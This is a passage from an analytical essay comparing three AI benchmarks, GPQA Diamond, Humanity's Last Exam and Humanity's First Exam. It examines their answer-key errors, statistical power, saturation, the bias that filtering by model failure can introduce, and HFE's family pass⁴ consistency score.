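Test settings other than the prompt can matter even more. *The Metanym Game* (2026) gave GPQA's 198 hardest questions to twelve models and at first cut off each reply at 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82 out of 198, or 41%, because 103 of its replies contained no readable answer. It was right on 82 of the other 95, or 86%. The testers then raised the limit to 8,192 tokens and repeated the unreadable questions, but 13 replies were still unreadable. The model could therefore have scored at most 93.4%, below the 95.45% that Vals AI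 lists for it.

That example concerns a length limit, and the effect of wording alone is harder to isolate. Humanity's First Exam, the newest of the three suites below, comes close to isolating it by including four versions of every question, but the versions differ in more than wording.

### GPQA: careful labels, too few questions

David Rein and colleagues, including Bowman, introduced GPQA in 2023. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 four-option questions. Other specialists then tried to answer them, as did skilled people from outside each field, who could search the web and spent an average of over 30 minutes per question. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), these non-experts got 34% right, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The experts got 65%, or 74% after discounting questions on which they later recognised their own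 mistakes.

Most testers use only GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert validators answered correctly and at most one of three non-experts did. Bowman and Dahl objected to adversarial filtering mainly because it puts models that resemble the reference model at a disadvantage. GPQA Diamond has no obvious bias of this kind, because its questions were selected partly for wrong answers from people rather than from a model.

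The same rule guards against wrong labels, because a wrong answer key would remain only if two experts each picked the same wrong option as the question's writer. Still, *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that its own expert validators marked 7 of the 198 questions (3.5%) as unreliable.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical check instead and flagged 6 of 165 Diamond questions. On such questions, weaker models answer almost at random while stronger ones agree on an option that the key marks wrong. The key may be wrong, or the stronger models may have chosen an option that the question writers designed to attract people who know something about the subject but not enough. Only specialists could tell which, and the audit left the six questions unconfirmed.

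The small number of questions is a more serious weakness. On 1 September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro led Vals AI's ranking with 95.45%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20%. These scores correspond to 189 and 188.5 correct answers out of 198. (Vals AI asks each question with and without worked examples and probably averages the two results, which would explain the half.) The top ten models are within four and a half questions of one another. The 95% confidence interval for the leader's score runs from about 92% to 98%.

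Card and colleagues fitted a formula for how often GLUE systems disagree. By that formula, a model would need a true lead of about 5 points over one at 93% for the test's 198 questions to detect the difference with 80% power. General-purpose models may disagree more or less often than the GLUE systems did, but no plausible adjustment for this would let the test separate the leading models.

Models also have almost no room left to improve on GPQA Diamond. The top model missed nine questions. If these include the seven that Recchia and colleagues' experts considered unreliable, it made only two real mistakes, but a later system would need to correctly answer at least six questions that the top model missed, and miss none that it got right, for a significant lead. Vals AI no longer runs GPQA Diamond on new models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) had already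 called it "clearly saturated" in May. GPT-4 scored 39% on the Diamond questions when GPQA came out, and the test was useful for about as long as GLUE and SuperGLUE combined.

### Humanity's Last Exam: enough questions, doubtful answers

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI set out to build a test on which models would not reach top scores so quickly. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions in mathematics, the sciences, engineering, the humanities and other subjects. Most are short-answer rather than multiple-choice, and some include an image. The organisers invited academics and other specialists to submit questions and offered $500,000 in prizes.

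Several leading models tried to answer each question before anyone reviewed it, and the organisers rejected the question if the models succeeded. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 produced a question that the models got wrong. Specialist reviewers then reduced these to the final set, but they did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

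Combining a filter based on model failure with a brief human review was risky, because the filter lets through nearly every question with a wrong answer key. If only 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key, that would be 2,100 questions, or 16% of the 13,000 that reached reviewers. Much of the work of removing them would then be left to reviewers who had five minutes for problems meant to challenge specialists.

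#### What the audits found

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and concluded that published research directly contradicted about 29% (± 3.7 points) of the answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the audit combined human reviewers with AI analysis, and that FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

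The organisers ran their own checks and got lower figures. Their experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the public set and 18% in a subset covering biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if they rely on a single reviewer, so part of the dispute with FutureHouse is about how many experts must object before a question counts as faulty. Both sides found far more doubtful answers than GPQA Diamond has.

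Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba audited all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the written solution separately, while several models attempted each question eight times. In-house experts made the final decision, accepting 668 questions unchanged, revising 1,143, and labelling the remaining 689 "uncertain".

These numbers make HLE look worse than it is. Many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the written solution, which isn't scored, and "uncertain" often means the team lacked the expertise to decide. In physics, engineering and the humanities, for example, most of the questions that failed the first check were hard to verify rather than clearly wrong.

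One revised question is about *speculative decoding*, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word. The question is how often the second model should accept the draft if the two models are the same. The original answer was "less than 1", because the hardware rounds numbers slightly differently in the two steps. The auditors changed it to exactly 1, as the theory predicts. An engineer could defend the original answer as a description of real machines, so the problem looks more like an unclear question than a careless mistake.

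#### Faulty questions were often easier ones

The next table shows how corrections affected five models in February 2026. It covers text-only questions, and "faulty" means that the auditors changed the question or its answer. A model's overall gain should equal its gain on the faulty questions multiplied by their share of the test, so the last column divides the overall gain by the gain on faulty questions to estimate that share. It is about 26% for all five models.

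| Model | All questions: original / corrected | Faulty questions: original / corrected | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% / 48.2% | 19.0% / 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% / 46.8% | 20.0% / 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% / 43.3% | 14.4% / 52.5% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% / 38.8% | 14.2% / 48.2% | 36% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% / 29.0% | 8.3% / 43.1% | 24% |

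For the weaker models, the corrected questions were much easier than the rest. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 43% of them correctly, compared with 24% of the others. One would expect this because HLE selected questions that models failed. Those with correct answer keys had to be hard, but a fairly easy question could be included if its key was wrong.

The auditors used models to find suspicious questions and suggest repairs, so the corrected answers may lean towards those that models tend to produce. This is another possible explanation for the large gains on corrected questions. Alibaba also makes the Qwen models, which the team included in its tests. Experts made the final decisions, but the gains would be more convincing if specialists who had seen no model's answers confirmed a sample of the corrections.

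The corrections narrowed some gaps between these five models but did not change their order. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2, for example, fell from 7.1 points to 4.9. The flawed test was therefore adequate for ranking these models but misleading about how far apart they were.

The errors also distorted HLE's *calibration error*, which measures the mismatch between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. On the faulty questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections. Much of its apparent overconfidence there came from being marked wrong for answers the auditors considered right.

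#### What HLE can and cannot detect

HLE has 2,500 questions, which give it much more statistical power than GPQA Diamond. A score near 40% has a margin of error of about 2 points. If two models' results differ on a quarter of the questions, the test can detect a true gap of about 3 points with 80% power. That is enough to distinguish Gemini 3 Pro from GPT-5.2 but not from Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 1.5 points lower on the original questions.

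The highest of these scores were 40.4% on the original text questions and 48.2% on the corrected ones, and newer models have since replaced the ones that earned them. The scores left plenty of room for improvement on HLE in February 2026, though how much is unclear because nobody knows how many of the 689 uncertain questions have a correct answer in the key.

The filter may also have biased the ranking against models related to the ones the organisers used to choose questions. Those models date from 2024, and any disadvantage has probably faded as developers replaced them, though nobody seems to have measured it.

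### Humanity's First Exam: simple questions, every time

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach to difficulty in *Humanity's First Exam* (HFE), which uses tasks that most people find trivial. They observe that models that solve research problems still sometimes fail such tasks. One item shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

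The team at Google began with failures that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. To become a *seed prompt*, a question had to meet three requirements:

- It tests a single skill, such as counting objects or following a rule about format.
- At least one of five models gets it wrong at least once in four tries. The five were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.1 Flash-Lite, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6.
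- It is easy to explain, people can solve it without special knowledge, and a failure by a leading model would look absurd.

In all, 321 seeds passed. The final test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes each family as one seed and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout. Google published about a fifth of the prompts and kept the rest private, so HFE is better protected from contamination than GPQA.

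#### Three ways to count success

Most benchmarks report *pass@1*, the share of items that a model gets right on a single try. *Pass@4* is the share that it gets right at least once in four tries. HFE adds *pass⁴*, the share that it gets right on all four. If a model has a probability *p* of success on each try at an item, and the tries are independent, the three scores for that item are

*p*, 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴ and *p*⁴.

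If a model has a *p* = 0.9 chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, its pass@1 is 90%, its pass@4 (at least one success in four attempts) is 99.99%, and its pass⁴ (success on all four) is 66%. Pass@4 makes this model look almost perfect, but a user who relies on it four times has about a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one failure.

HFE's main score, *family pass⁴*, also requires the model to succeed across the four related prompts. The top five of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single try. All five reached 100% on the family version of pass@4, so none of them failed a family completely. But their family pass⁴ scores averaged only 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scoring highest.

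Part of this drop is arithmetic, because several successes in a row are less likely than one. If a family has four prompts, each tried four times, a model that is right 97% of the time, with randomly scattered mistakes, would get all sixteen answers right in only 61% of families. The top five did much better, so their mistakes must be concentrated in a minority of families, which suggests particular weaknesses more than random slips. This fits the paper's breakdown of errors, in which 73% of wrong answers were on visual perception, where giving models more time to reason helped far less than it did on text.

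#### The margin of error with 136 families

Prompts in the same family resemble one another, so the number of independent observations is closer to 136 than to 544. For a score *s* on *n* families, the margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*).

With *s* = 0.858 and *n* = 136, this gives a margin of ±5.9 points for a single model. The Wilson interval for the leader's 92.4% runs from about 87% to 96%.

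When two models get different results on 12% of families, a paired comparison on HFE has 80% power to detect a true gap of about 8 points. The 12-point gap between first and fifth place is probably real. A gap of 3 or 4 points between models next to each other in the ranking amounts to four or five families and could easily be chance.

The stricter score makes the leading models easier to tell apart by eye because it widens the spread between them from 2 points to 12. But it also widens the margin of error, and adding more families would help more than scoring more strictly.

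#### Are the labels good enough for such a strict rule?

Simple questions should have reliable answers, and the scores support this. A model that matches 98% of the keys on a single try leaves little room for wrong ones. (It could match a wrong key, but it is unlikely to do so often on questions about mugs and letters.)

A bad prompt affects family pass⁴ much more, though, because a single one can fail a whole family. Ten bad prompts in ten different families would be less than 2% of the test but would lower a model's score by 7.4 points, nearly all of the leader's shortfall. Ambiguity is a bigger danger here than a plainly wrong answer key. If a picture shows a mug half hidden behind another, a model may reasonably count it on one try and leave it out on the next. HFE would record that as unreliability.

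People would also have trouble getting every version of a task right every time. Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that a majority of people can complete, which is a much weaker standard. A fair human baseline for family pass⁴ would require the same person to answer all the related prompts repeatedly.

#### Does the choice of seeds tilt the ranking?

HFE's filter is less strict than Adversarial NLI's, which required the reference model to get every test item wrong. To be kept, a seed needed only one wrong answer in 20 tries, spread over five models from three companies. A seed with a 5% chance of failure on each try has a 64% chance of passing the filter, and one with a 1% chance of failure still has an 18% chance. A reference model can therefore score well on the finished test. The filter also applied only to seeds, which are a quarter of the prompts.

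The filter could still disadvantage models that resemble the five. Suppose it keeps 35% of a large pool of simple questions. Models A and B each fail 10% of the pool, but A shares many weaknesses with one of the five, so the filter keeps 80% of the questions that A fails and only 40% of those that B fails. A then fails 8/35 of the test and B fails 4/35. They score 77% and 89% despite doing equally well on the full pool, and that gap is as wide as the one between HFE's first and fifth places.

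These proportions are invented, and the real effect may be much smaller. But two of the five reference models came from Google, two from Anthropic, and only one from OpenAI. A tilt from this imbalance would favor an OpenAI model, and one does lead. That model, GPT-6.2 Astra, may also simply be the most reliable. The result is evidence against the suspicion that Google built the test to flatter its own models.

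Google could settle much of this with data it presumably has. It could publish which of the five models failed each seed. Then, for each reference model, it could rank all 18 models again using only the seeds that reference model failed, much as Phang and colleagues did for NLI. If HFE's ranking stays the same whichever reference model is used to select the seeds, that would answer most of the objection.

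As Humanity's First Exam grows, more of its tasks may be chosen because leading models fail them. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that Google launched the test with a three-week competition, offering $50,000 to people who find more tasks that leading models fail. Such tasks are useful for finding faults, but if Google adds them to the ranking, the results will depend partly on which models the entrants targeted.

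#### Absurd mistakes and costly mistakes

HFE's third requirement for seeds, that a failure must look absurd, creates a separate validity problem because it favours mistakes that people would share online. A model that occasionally misreads a date on an invoice could cost a business far more than one that miscounts mugs, but nobody would share the invoice error. Coverage is also uneven. HFE has 13 families for following restrictive instructions but only two for reasoning about causes and hypothetical situations, so a model's score on the second skill is almost no evidence of its ability.

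Researchers disagree about whether these failures matter in practice. Epoch AI expects models to catch many of these mistakes themselves during longer tasks, and thinks such tests mainly serve to counter claims that AI is infallible. Kelly and colleagues reply in effect that many automated processes can't tolerate occasional failures, however simple the task. HFE can't settle this because it tests only single replies. Settling it would require predictive evidence, for instance that models with higher family pass⁴ scores also need fewer corrections when they process real invoices.

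### Knowledge, perception and language

None of the three suites is mainly a test of language understanding. GPQA's non-experts were skilled and could read the English in the questions, but they scored only nine percentage points above guessing because they lacked scientific knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Inspect lists GPQA under "knowledge" for the same reason. HLE requires the same kind of expertise in more subjects.

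A model has to understand a question to answer it, so a high score on either test is some evidence of comprehension. A low score is hardly any evidence against it, and a gap between two models' scores could come entirely from differences in chemistry knowledge.

HFE requires little specialist knowledge, but models' errors on it are mostly errors of perception. Its text prompts come closer to testing language understanding, particularly those that test whether a model obeys a restriction or notices a false assumption. Measuring language understanding would require separate scores for these prompts, and there may be too few prompt families to compare leading models. MMLU and its successor MMLU-Pro aren't good substitutes, because they are mostly exams in school and university subjects.

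All three suites also fail Bowman and Dahl's fourth criterion because none of their scores isolates a social bias. GPQA reports accuracy, HLE adds calibration, and HFE adds consistency. A tester could run BBQ alongside any of them. HFE's format would also suit a built-in bias test, in which a family keeps the task the same and changes only a person's name, sex or apparent ethnicity in the text or picture. A model whose answer depended on that detail would fail the family, which would give its developer a reason to fix the problem.

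The table sets the three suites against the criteria. The detectable gaps are the rough estimates made above, for 80% power.

| | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam | Humanity's First Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly measures | scientific knowledge and reasoning | expert knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | consistency on simple tasks, especially visual ones |
| Size | 198 questions | 2,500 questions | 544 prompts in 136 families |
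| Validity | narrow but clear scope; questions public | broad scope; private set helps detect overfitting | uneven coverage; favours absurd-looking failures; most prompts private |
| Labels | 3.5% marked unreliable | organisers' experts disputed 15.4% | probably good, but one bad prompt can fail a family |
| Detectable gap | about 5 points, more than separates the leaders | about 3 points | about 8 points |
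| Selected by model failure | no | yes, using several models | seeds only, using five models |
| Bias measure | none | none | none |
| Top score | 95.5% (September 2026) | 40.4% original, 48.2% corrected, text only (February 2026) | 92.4% family pass⁴ (November 2026) |
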